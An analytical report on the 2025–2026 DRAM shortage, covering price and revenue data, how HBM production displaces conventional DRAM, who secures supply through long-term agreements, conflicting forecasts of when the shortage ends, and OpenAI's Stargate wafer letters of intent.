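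Some evidence from 2026 points to high prices more than to a shortage. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reports that in July producers were still delivering the volumes they had agreed with PC and module makers. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of 22 July reports that spot trading was thin that month, partly because buyers refused to pay rising prices. A buyer who turns down chips because they cost too much does not face a shortage in the strict sense. But the same bulletin puts TrendForce's "sufficiency ratio", which compares supply with demand, already below zero and forecasts a further fall in 2027. DRAM was short in 2026 for buyers who depended on getting more volume at contract prices. Many makers of consumer devices could get DRAM, but its cost forced them to charge prices at which they could not sell enough products.

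### From the 2022 glut to the 2025 surge

The shortage followed a glut. Demand for PCs and phones slumped after the pandemic, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cut production in 2022 and 2023 to stop prices from falling. In 2024 AI companies began buying HBM in large quantities, and total memory sales rose nearly 79% to $165 billion, according to CSIS. Conventional DRAM was not yet scarce, and its contract prices were still falling in the first quarter of 2025. Total DRAM revenue dropped 5.5% that quarter to $27.0 billion, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Buyers still had the stronger bargaining position on price when NVIDIA opened talks in May 2025 about HBM for the following year, according to the same TrendForce article.

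Prices rose first for older products. Producers were discontinuing DDR4 and LPDDR4 in the first half of 2025, and the resulting shortages spread to every kind of conventional DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. Late in the year, demand for newer types jumped as well. As cloud companies moved from training AI models to running them for users, they began to expand their general-purpose servers along with their AI servers, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). General-purpose servers use conventional DRAM, but producers had by then diverted many of their wafers to HBM.

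DRAM prices rose faster than market analysts expected. TrendForce first forecast that conventional contract prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then raised its forecast to 18–23% at the end of October (TrendForce, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). They rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq (2026). Counterpoint measured a further rise of 80–90% in early 2026, when the price of a 64 GB server module went from $450 to over $900 in one quarter (GamesBeat, *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026*, 2026).

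TrendForce's revenue figures show the same pattern. The amounts for the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were each calculated from the growth rate TrendForce gave for the following quarter.

| Quarter | World DRAM revenue | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $27.0 billion | −5.5% |
| Q2 2025 | $31.6 billion | +17% |
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +30.9% |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29.4% |
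| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

### How much of the growth is price

Counterpoint, which counts separately from TrendForce, estimates that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier. TrendForce's figures show a similar rise of 365%, from the $41.4 billion reported for the third quarter of 2025 in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025).

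Counterpoint also found that producers shipped about 4% more bits, at an average of $1.90 per gigabit. The 4% is the change since the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), though TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* makes it look like a yearly change by pairing it with the yearly rise in revenue. A quarterly change also fits the other figures. If revenue rose 24.5% in the quarter and volume 4%, the average price rose about 20%, a little more than the 13–18% that TrendForce had forecast for conventional contract prices. A 4% rise over a whole year would mean that output had barely grown, whereas Counterpoint had projected that DRAM production would grow 24% in 2026 (GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soared up to 50% in Q4*).

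If shipments grew by 24% over the year, the average price rose about 3.8-fold, from $0.50 to $1.90 per gigabit, and higher prices would still account for most of the revenue growth. At the peak of the last boom, in 2018, server modules cost about $1 per gigabit.

Prices vary widely around the average, depending on the buyer. The $48 DDR5 chip costs $3.00 per gigabit. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs reached $27.50 in October, or $3.44 per gigabit, so buyers who needed DDR4 paid more per bit than those who could use DDR5. The average is lower partly because it includes other products and partly because some large buyers pay capped prices. Conventional DRAM has also contributed more to the increase than HBM has. DDR revenue rose 500% in a year and LPDDR revenue nearly 400%, while HBM revenue nearly doubled, according to ifeng.

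TrendForce forecasts that in the fourth quarter of 2026, conventional DRAM contract prices will rise 10–15% and overall DRAM contract prices, including HBM, will rise 15–20%. It also expects DRAM revenue of $1,153 billion in 2027, 69% more than in 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). That implies revenue of about $682 billion for 2026 and therefore about $238 billion for the fourth quarter.

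### Why supply responds slowly

Prices like these would normally attract new supply, but CSIS estimates that a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start working. SK hynix gives the same explanation and adds that the newest processes are technically difficult. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new fabs to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028.

Money is no longer the main obstacle to adding capacity. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and it plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in the whole year, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The company could afford much more, but more spending now cannot make up for the years when it was not building. It may also choose to build more slowly than it can, since it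 has told investors that it will adjust the size and timing of its investment, which leaves it free to slow down if demand weakens.

In the meantime, producers can fill the remaining space in their newest buildings and move existing lines to processes that yield more bits per wafer. SK hynix plans to run its M15X fab at full capacity by the end of 2026, but mainly to make HBM4. In July, TrendForce expected the supply of ordinary server modules to grow only 15–20% in 2027, far more slowly than shipments of the CPUs they are used with, because HBM and LPDDR modules for AI servers are taking so many wafers. Buyers of older types of DRAM have to wait for Taiwanese producers, whose new fabs are still under construction, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (8 July 2026).

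Supply grew in 2026, so slow construction alone would not multiply the price. Buyers must also find it hard to do without DRAM. If a 1% rise in price made them buy 1.8% less, as Irwin and Klenow assumed for earlier decades, demand would have had to grow almost 14-fold in a year to raise the price 3.8-fold with 24% more bits on the market. If a 1% rise made them buy only 0.3% less, demand would have had to grow by about 85%. The 0.3% figure is hypothetical, but the true figure must be closer to it than to 1.8%. A cloud company that has paid for a building, a power supply and accelerators will pay a great deal for the memory needed to use them.

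### Who gets the chips

Large buyers have secured much of the supply through long-term agreements. SK hynix has signed them with 14 customers, including the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). The agreements typically run for five years, with prices that follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). They cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

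TrendForce estimates that price ceilings in such agreements cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy across the industry. The increases therefore fall mainly on other buyers. If the ceilings kept prices flat for half the volume, prices for the other half would have to rise by 20–30% to produce the 10–15% average increase that TrendForce forecasts. Most ceilings probably allow some increase, which would narrow the difference.

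Customers whose agreements cap their prices can also push up prices for customers without caps. After signing their agreements, North American cloud companies ordered more server modules outside them. According to Evertiq, these orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. A hospital group buying a few servers was competing with the cloud companies for the same modules.

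Small buyers have little to offer a producer in return for priority. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reportedly told suppliers in 2025 that they would take as much memory as was available, at any price. Some suppliers have demanded prepayment or faster payment, which a small company may be unable to finance. The head of Phison, a Taiwanese company that makes controllers for flash storage, claimed in early 2026 that at least one manufacturer wanted three years' payment upfront, in cash, for NAND flash. DRAM producers have just as much bargaining power.

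According to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025), hyperscalers and the leading PC and phone brands had steady stocks at the end of December, while module makers and companies that build servers for businesses had shrinking stocks and faced severe shortages. Producers were still prioritising servers over PCs and phones in September 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis* (2026). Counterpoint expected servers to provide 56% of all memory revenue in 2026, up from 37% the year before, according to The Korea Times (2026). CSIS puts data centres' share of memory output at about 70%. Data centres have generally paid more per bit, so their share of revenue should be higher than their share of output. The two projections are therefore hard to reconcile unless they define the customers differently, but both show a rapid shift towards data centres.

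Long-term agreements carry a risk for the buyer too. If the market price falls below the agreed range, customers with agreements will pay more than those without.

### Are deliveries shrinking or growing?

In October 2026, unnamed industry sources predicted that the biggest producers would deliver 30% to 50% less DRAM until sometime in the first half of 2027 (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). TrendForce, however, expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as producers expand capacity and adopt newer processes.

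The two statements are probably about different customers. TrendForce is referring to all the bits the industry ships, while the 30–50% cut most likely applies to what the big producers sell to module makers. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that module makers had already received notices from these producers as they tightened supply. If Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cut their total output by 30%, the world's DRAM supply would fall by about a quarter, and there is no sign of fabs standing idle on that scale.

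Total DRAM shipments can grow even while module makers, which supply small businesses and computer shops, lose much of their supply. If module makers normally took a tenth of the world's DRAM bits, a 40% cut in their deliveries would free 4% of world output for other customers, about as much as total shipments grew in the third quarter.

### PCs, phones and other industries

HP told investors in early 2026 that memory made up 35% of the cost of materials in its PCs, up from 15–18% one quarter earlier. PC and phone shipments fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar. The market research firm IDC expects phone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026, about twice the decline forecasters had predicted early in the year. Apple raised the starting prices of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100 and then reportedly cut its component orders. Samsung made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won in the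 third quarter, but its mobile and network division lost money.

High prices cause most of this. Phone makers have cut production because customers will not pay for more expensive phones, and some sell models with less memory instead. But falling sales do not bring prices down as they normally would. TrendForce found weak demand for graphics memory in July 2026, yet graphics memory prices kept rising because producers were moving capacity to other products.

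For carmakers, telecoms companies and makers of medical devices, the main danger is failing to get chips, rather than paying more for them. DRAM is a small part of the cost of a car, so the manufacturer can absorb a high price, but it cannot sell a car with a missing chip. Replacing a chip in a vehicle or medical device can also require new tests, which makes it hard to switch from an older type of DRAM that producers are abandoning.

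In June 2026 a coalition of American trade associations, whose members included telecoms providers, carmakers, medical device makers and retailers, wrote to ask the Trump administration to address the shortage. They argued that demand from AI data centres was reducing supply and raising costs for other industries. *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026) reported the appeal as a warning of higher prices in cars, medicine and telecoms. The associations represent buyers who would benefit from government help, so their letter is evidence of concern more than of actual harm. CSIS agrees with them that the problem goes beyond price, but its main evidence is that SK hynix has sold out, which is weak evidence about the older chips these industries use. CSIS also gives no count of cars or devices that went unbuilt. In July, TrendForce found that demand for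 memory in cars and networking equipment was holding up relatively well, which would be surprising if a lack of DRAM had already stopped many production lines.

The effects on universities and public bodies have to be inferred from how they buy. They buy many of their servers from the business server makers that faced severe shortages at the end of 2025, and they often work with budgets set a year or more in advance. The 16 memory modules in a server with 1 TB of DRAM would have cost $7,200 at the contract price of late 2025 and over $14,400 a few months later. A university with a fixed grant would have had to buy fewer servers or servers with less memory, even if its supplier could deliver.

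The evidence that shortages harm defence contractors is also indirect. Contractors buy small volumes, often of older types, so they are in a weak position when producers allocate by size and profit. Micron's Virginia plant serves defence customers and offers some protection. Governments can also demand priority for military orders, which telecoms companies cannot do for theirs. Delays are plausible, but this evidence does not show that any weapons programme has gone without DRAM.

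### When will it end?

Forecasts of the end differ by about three years, and several of the forecasters have something to gain.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Price rises shrink during 2027 and may stop in the second half; contract prices fall from early 2028 if server growth slows | Sells market research to the industry |
| Counterpoint | Prices stabilise around mid-2027, but supply stays tight because the main new fabs open in 2028 | Sells market research to the industry |
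| Gerry Chen, Team Group | No price falls in 2027; supply and demand balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Earns more when prices rise |
| SK hynix | Demand exceeds supply through 2030 | Sells memory and long-term agreements, and needs investors' confidence |

If DRAM prices stabilize as TrendForce forecasts, they would still be very high. The firm expects conventional DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. TrendForce predicts that prices for all DRAM products will fall from the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), but the fall would start from that higher level.

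TrendForce's record is also a reason for caution. It badly underestimated the price rise at the end of 2025. On 6 November 2026 it expected price rises to gain momentum in the first quarter of 2027, but on 18 November it expected them to slow. A research firm has less reason than a producer to prefer one answer, but it depends on suppliers and buyers for much of its information.

SK hynix has repeated its forecast when investors' confidence mattered a great deal. In July, just after the company had raised $26.5 billion by selling shares in the United States, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said the shortage would be worst in 2027 and continue beyond 2030 (杨, in *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺*). In August he saw no sign of oversupply and said any downturn would be gradual, according to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). By October the company's shares had fallen just over half from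 their mid-year peak because investors feared AI spending would slow.

Kwak argues that customers would not sign the long-term agreements unless they too expected a long shortage. The five-year commitment gives this argument some weight, but customers may also sign as insurance against a shortage they think fairly unlikely, because an idle data centre costs so much. The agreements can also protect SK hynix's income without proving that DRAM will be scarce.

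At least until the end of 2027, the forecasts from TrendForce and SK hynix conflict less than *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) suggests. TrendForce mainly predicts prices, while SK hynix compares demand with supply. Prices can be flat while some buyers still cannot get enough DRAM, particularly when agreements cap prices. From 2028 the two forecasts are much harder to reconcile, because contract prices would be unlikely to fall for every type of DRAM while producers were turning customers away.

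Which view is right depends mostly on the cloud companies. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* forecast that their capital spending would grow 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. These figures imply that the companies would spend about 9% less on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and processors. They seem unlikely to buy so much more memory while cutting back on the equipment that uses it. They would have to raise their budgets further, buy less memory, or pay less for it.

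There are early signs of the latter. By November TrendForce had lowered its revenue forecast for 2027 because some cloud companies were reducing their orders for server memory from the fourth quarter of 2026. Other cloud companies quickly bought the DRAM, so that market stayed tight. They did not buy enough of the NAND flash, and TrendForce now expects oversupply and falling prices there in 2027, a year after flash prices jumped 80–90% in a single quarter. DRAM may not follow, because HBM adds to demand for it and its producers have less spare capacity. But Shih points out that memory booms have always ended once new fabs began to deliver. The main new fabs are due around 2028, so TrendForce's date is better supported than SK hynix's, unless AI demand grows fast enough to absorb all their output.

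## How a memory shortage reaches AI accelerators and servers

AI data centres are a main cause of the DRAM shortage and are also affected by it. An AI server needs HBM for its accelerators and conventional DRAM for its CPUs, and producers make both on the same kind of wafers. Accelerator makers cannot finish their products when HBM is short, and finished accelerators may have no working server to go into if conventional DRAM is short. Even when both are available, high prices mean a given budget buys fewer machines.

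### How many wafers HBM takes

The trade ratio is the number of bits of conventional DRAM a producer could have made with the wafer capacity used for one bit of HBM. Micron put it at three to one against DDR5 in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and warned that it rises with each generation of HBM. In June 2025, according to the call transcript *MU (2025 - Q3)*, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, put the ratio at about 3 for HBM3E and above 3 for HBM4. He expected it to approach 4 with HBM4E, which Micron plans to ramp up in 2027.

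Later figures fit that path but are not much more precise. In May 2026, two months after Micron began shipping HBM4 for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, its operations chief still said only that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit (Otto, 2026, *Micron*). TrendForce puts the ratio at three to four (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Samsung and SK hynix build their stacks differently from Micron, so their ratios may differ somewhat.

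The ratio has two parts:

trade ratio = (wafer area per HBM bit ÷ wafer area per conventional bit) × (conventional yield ÷ HBM yield)

HBM dies need extra area for the vertical wires and the very wide connection to the accelerator. HBM4 has twice as many data lines as HBM3E, and Mehrotra attributed its higher ratio to its larger die. Stacking losses also reduce HBM's yield. Suppose 90% of conventional dies work, but only 70% of the dies meant for HBM end up in a working stack. Yield then contributes a factor of 1.29, and an HBM die would have to use 2.3 times as much area per bit to bring the ratio to 3. If the producer makes the base die in its own fabs, as Micron does, and it is as large as the others, it adds one die to every twelve, or about 8%.

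HBM can displace even more conventional DRAM when it is made on an older process. Micron makes HBM4 on its 1-beta process, while its newest conventional DRAM uses 1-gamma, which yields about 30% more bits per wafer. If the ratio of 3 compares products on the same process, a wafer of HBM4 displaces about 3.9 times as many bits as it provides wherever Micron could have used 1-gamma instead.

The effect on supply is easiest to see with 100 wafers. Count the bits on one conventional wafer as one unit:

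| Wafers for HBM | Trade ratio | HBM bits | Conventional bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 6.7 | 80 | 86.7 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 26.7 | 4 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 80 |

Moving 20 wafers to HBM cuts conventional output by 20% and total output by 13%. Moving 30 cuts conventional output by 30% and total output by 20%. In the last row, the ratio rises from 3 to 4 while demand for HBM stays the same. The producer then needs a third more wafers for HBM, and conventional output falls 8% below its level in the 20-wafer case.

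SK hynix falls within this range. It had HBM capacity of about 160,000 wafers a month in October 2025, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*, and total DRAM capacity of about 620,000 in February 2026, according to Contrary Research. HBM therefore accounts for roughly 26% of its wafer capacity. If an HBM wafer yields a third as many bits as a conventional DRAM wafer, the company makes about 17% fewer bits than it would if it made only conventional DRAM.

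*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) traces shortages in many industries to demand for HBM. The example suggests that this is only part of the explanation. A producer that raises its HBM share from 20 to 30 of every 100 wafers in a year loses an eighth of its conventional output, but better processes and fuller use of fabs were expected to raise the industry's total bit output by 20% or more in 2026, so conventional supply probably still grew. For conventional DRAM prices to multiply, demand also had to rise sharply, and much of that demand came from AI servers too.

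### Does HBM limit the number of accelerators?

An accelerator maker needs a complete set of parts for each product:

finished accelerators = the smallest of (logic dies, packaging capacity, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

The logic die is the processor itself, and the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC makes most of these dies. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, using a process called CoWoS that mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on an interposer. Each NVIDIA Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of HBM. If NVIDIA had enough dies and packaging for one million Rubin GPUs but only 7.2 million HBM stacks, it could finish only 900,000 GPUs, and more dies from TSMC would not raise that number.

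In 2025, the main limits on AI accelerator production were packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM that year, but only 12% of advanced logic output. A designer short of logic wafers could therefore outbid phone and PC companies for theirs. Other buyers had little packaging or HBM to give up, so making more accelerators required new packaging and HBM capacity.

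The evidence for 2026 is mixed but suggests that HBM is a tighter limit than CoWoS capacity. Using TrendForce's figures, TechSoda says in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* that the CoWoS shortfall would narrow from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end, and concludes that HBM has become the tighter limit. Micron had allocated all its HBM for 2026 before the year began. In April, Samsung said that it was meeting a record-low share of its customers' demand for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*.

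With packaging capacity 10% short, HBM would be the tighter limit only if its own shortfall were larger. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research service, puts the 2026 shortfall for all DRAM at only 1–2%. The shortfall for HBM alone could be much wider, but this figure doesn't show whether it is. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported in July that tight capacity at TSMC, in both packaging and its most advanced logic processes, was still leaving NVIDIA and others short. Epoch AI had also expected logic to become a more serious limit once chips such as Rubin moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

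SK hynix shipped 7.4% less HBM in the second quarter than analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). That could mean HBM was hard to make, customers were waiting for packaging, or analysts misjudged the switch to HBM4. HBM supply will probably be a tighter limit than packaging by the end of 2026, since TSMC has been closing the packaging gap while HBM producers wait for new fabs. But if HBM supply improved even slightly, TSMC's packaging capacity would soon become the limit.

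A shortage of electric power limits the deployment of accelerators rather than their production. A data centre without enough power can leave finished accelerators in storage, and a cloud company in that position would gain little from more HBM until it had the power to run them.

HBM has also become the largest part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending on AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at about 13–14%. TrendForce puts the average HBM price for 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit, so the 288 GB on a Rubin GPU would cost about $3,850. Rubin's HBM4 probably costs more than that average. At TrendForce's 2027 range for HBM4, $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, the same 288 GB would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

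Demand for HBM per accelerator is also rising. CSIS expects a single NVIDIA processor to carry up to 384 GB of HBM by 2027. If the trade ratio also reaches 4, that HBM would take 78% more wafer capacity than 288 GB at a ratio of 3.

Accelerator designers could respond by using less memory. TrendForce suggests that cloud companies may cut the amount of HBM in future AI chips to meet their targets for the number of chips. For example, replacing Rubin's 12-layer stacks with 8-layer ones would leave each GPU with 192 GB, and the same number of DRAM dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs, as long as TSMC could supply the other parts. However, the GPUs would have less room for long contexts. With a 70 GB model loaded, a 288 GB GPU has room for five conversations of 128,000 tokens, and a 192 GB GPU has room for two. One hundred of the larger GPUs could hold 500 such conversations, while 150 of the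 smaller ones could hold only 300, so a memory shortage may not show up in the number of accelerators shipped. The extra GPUs would be more useful for short prompts, because each would have about the same bandwidth as before.

### Why AI servers need so much conventional DRAM

An accelerator also needs a CPU to feed it data and run the software around the model, and that CPU has its own DRAM. Ifeng reports that Counterpoint found cloud companies' AI systems have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two and may approach one. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, each CPU socket has 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. A system with both changes would have almost six times as much conventional DRAM per GPU.

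AI agents are the main reason. Between calls to the model, an agent searches databases, runs programs and uses other software, and most of that work happens on the CPU. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the Vera CPU in May 2026 as a processor for these tasks, according to Otto.

The key-value cache is another reason, because data centres save HBM by buying more conventional DRAM to hold it. While an agent waits for a program to finish, the server can move its cache out of scarce HBM to the CPU's DRAM or to flash storage. Bringing it back later is much faster than recomputing it. In October 2025, SK hynix named this practice as a cause of rising memory demand, according to TrendForce. The caches for the long conversations in the earlier example take 42.9 GB each, so about 35 fit in 1.5 TB.

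At the average price of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, 1.5 TB of DRAM costs roughly $23,000. A year earlier, at about $0.50 per gigabit, it would have cost $6,000. The price depends on the type of DRAM and the buyer's contract, but even with a large discount it would be much higher than a year earlier.

A rack with 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs holds 54 TB of conventional DRAM and 20.7 TB of HBM. At the average prices above, the conventional DRAM would cost about $820,000 and the HBM about $280,000. But the HBM takes more wafer capacity. At a trade ratio of 3, it takes as much as 62 TB of conventional DRAM, so the rack's memory uses the equivalent of 116 TB. That would be enough for nearly 10,000 phones with 12 GB each, which Micron says is the amount in most flagship phones.

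TrendForce estimates that HBM and standard server modules together take 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. It expects the supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow another 27% in 2027 as producers adopt newer processes and new fabs begin to add output.

### Why HBM now earns less per wafer

Many accounts attribute the shortage to HBM's higher profits. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) made this argument in January 2026, when it was still reasonable. Analysts it cites put the 2025 price of conventional DRAM at $0.36 per gigabit for Samsung and $0.40 for SK hynix. HBM probably sold for about $1.55 per gigabit that year, assuming its price then rose to TrendForce's 2026 average by the 8% that analysts expected at Samsung. At a trade ratio of 3, a wafer yields a third as many gigabits of HBM as of conventional DRAM, so the HBM price is equivalent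 to $0.52 per gigabit of conventional DRAM. A wafer therefore brought in roughly a third more revenue as HBM.

The same analysts expected conventional prices to rise 54–116% in 2026, depending on the producer, and HBM prices only 1–22%. They had the direction right but greatly underestimated the rise in conventional DRAM prices. TrendForce now puts the rise in server DRAM contract prices at 64% in the second half of 2025 and about 270% in 2026, which together make prices roughly six times as high over eighteen months.

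HBM prices rose more slowly mainly because customers had agreed to them in advance. By December 2025, Micron had settled the price and volume of all the HBM it would make in 2026, whereas contract prices for conventional DRAM kept changing each quarter. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, had already described DRAM as splitting into two markets. He noted that increases in average DRAM prices, including HBM, had been shrinking since 2024, while spot prices had soared since May 2025.

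The result is a reversal of the incentive. The table divides HBM's price by the trade ratio to show what a producer earns from the wafer capacity that would otherwise make one gigabit of conventional DRAM:

| HBM price per gigabit | At a ratio of 3 | At a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.67 (2026 average) | $0.56 | $0.42 |
| $3.70 (2027 forecast) | $1.23 | $0.93 |
| $5.50 (top of the 2027 range for HBM4) | $1.83 | $1.38 |

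DRAM sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, and a common DDR5 chip cost $3.00 per gigabit under contract in September. Even the most expensive HBM4 in TrendForce's forecast would bring in less revenue per wafer than DRAM sold at these prices. HBM also costs more to package, so its profit compares even less favourably.

A producer interested only in next quarter's profit would move wafers from HBM back to conventional DRAM. Micron could do so fairly easily, since Mehrotra described its HBM capacity in 2025 as interchangeable with its capacity for other products. Yet the producers continue to expand HBM. SK hynix told investors in October 2025 that it allocates capacity based more on long-term agreements than on short-term differences in margin (Alpha Spread, *SK Hynix Inc*). HBM was still slightly more profitable at that time, so the company gave up no profit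 by taking this position.

Micron's recent results suggest that current profit alone does not determine who gets chips. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the company reached that margin in autumn 2026, but that consumer memory was its only business to ship less memory that quarter. The margin for the whole company was 87%, so current profit gave Micron no reason to cut consumer shipments. The cut is better explained by Micron's commitments to data-centre customers and its wish to keep those customers after the shortage.

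Producers can still use the high price of conventional DRAM when they negotiate HBM prices. Micron said in September that it had agreements for most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, which would bring HBM's gross margin closer to that of conventional DRAM (鲍, in *美光电话会*). TrendForce predicted in August that HBM contract prices would rise 70–140% in 2027, and by November its forecast was 122%. HBM production took wafers from conventional DRAM and helped make it scarce. AI companies now have to pay more for HBM because producers could earn so much by using those wafers for conventional DRAM.

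### Memory's share of data-centre spending

TrendForce forecasts that memory will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These figures include flash storage as well as DRAM. They presumably also include the HBM inside accelerators, which cloud companies pay for as part of the accelerator's price rather than as a separate item.

TrendForce's 47% figure is consistent with the size of the memory market. CSIS puts the combined spending of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet on AI-capable data centres at roughly $650 billion in 2026, and 47% of that is about $306 billion. TrendForce's quarterly figures and forecasts imply that the world will spend about $682 billion on DRAM in 2026. If the four companies spent the whole $306 billion on DRAM, they would account for 45% of that total. Spending on flash would lower that share, so the estimate fits the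 view that data centres take more than half of all memory. The 47% would have looked less plausible in April, when TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecast sales of only $706 billion for all types of memory chip, little more than TrendForce's figures now imply for DRAM alone.

The companies' own statements suggest a smaller effect. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a $190 billion spending outlook to higher component prices, and Meta raised its 2026 spending range by $10 billion for the same reason, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. If memory took 47% of Microsoft's budget, it would cost $89 billion. If higher memory prices accounted for the full $25 billion, those prices were 39% higher than they would otherwise have been, far less than TrendForce's sixfold rise for server DRAM.

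Several things could explain the difference. Microsoft may have compared prices with its previous forecast, which already included some of the increase. It may also buy much of its memory at capped prices, or have published the outlook before prices rose further. Memory may take much less than 47% of Microsoft's budget, because the company also spends heavily on land, buildings and power equipment. The 47% is a reasonable estimate for the group, but Microsoft's figures do not confirm it.

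If the four companies' spending grows by the 50% that TrendForce expects, it will reach $975 billion in 2027. A 68% share for memory would be $663 billion, 117% more than in 2026. With 27% more bits available, cloud companies would have to pay an average of about 71% more per bit. This is possible, since prices rose all through 2026 and HBM prices may more than double. But price ceilings in long-term agreements hold the average down, and since August some cloud companies have reduced their orders and TrendForce has begun to expect flash prices to fall. The 68% now looks like the upper end of what could happen.

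Even a lower share would affect how much computing power the companies can add. If memory accounts for $47 of a $100 budget and its price doubles, the same equipment costs $147, and a company that cannot raise its budget has to buy about a third less. So far the largest companies have raised their budgets instead. That may become harder. DRAMeXchange noted in July that some cloud providers already had negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning they spent more on operations and investment than they took in.

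### What OpenAI agreed with Samsung and SK hynix

OpenAI reportedly wants 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. This is the largest figure in the debate about AI and memory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix in Seoul in October 2025. According to DIGITIMES, both producers confirmed the figure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* reported that they confirmed OpenAI's demand could grow to that level, but they did not say that OpenAI had ordered that many wafers. The article also cited a Bloomberg report that the companies would supply whole wafers not yet cut into chips.

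The timing matters as much as the quantity. According to Contrary Research, Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, said that OpenAI was "seeking to order 900,000 semiconductor wafers in 2029". Taken literally, his words could mean 900,000 for the whole year, or 75,000 a month, although the producers' statements refer to a monthly figure.

Samsung and SK hynix could not have met that demand when they signed. Their combined capacity was about 1.3 million wafers a month in early 2026, and OpenAI would have needed 69% of that. If all the wafers were for HBM, it would also have needed over five times SK hynix's HBM capacity. The common claim that OpenAI would take 40% of the world's DRAM compares output in 2025 with demand that might exist in 2029, and there should be many more fabs by then.

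A letter of intent sets out what the parties hope to do. OpenAI's letters for the memory wafers create no enforceable duty to buy or deliver chips, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. The phrase "locked up" in that title is therefore misleading, and CSIS's statement that OpenAI reportedly "secured agreements" for the wafers also makes the arrangement sound firmer than it was.

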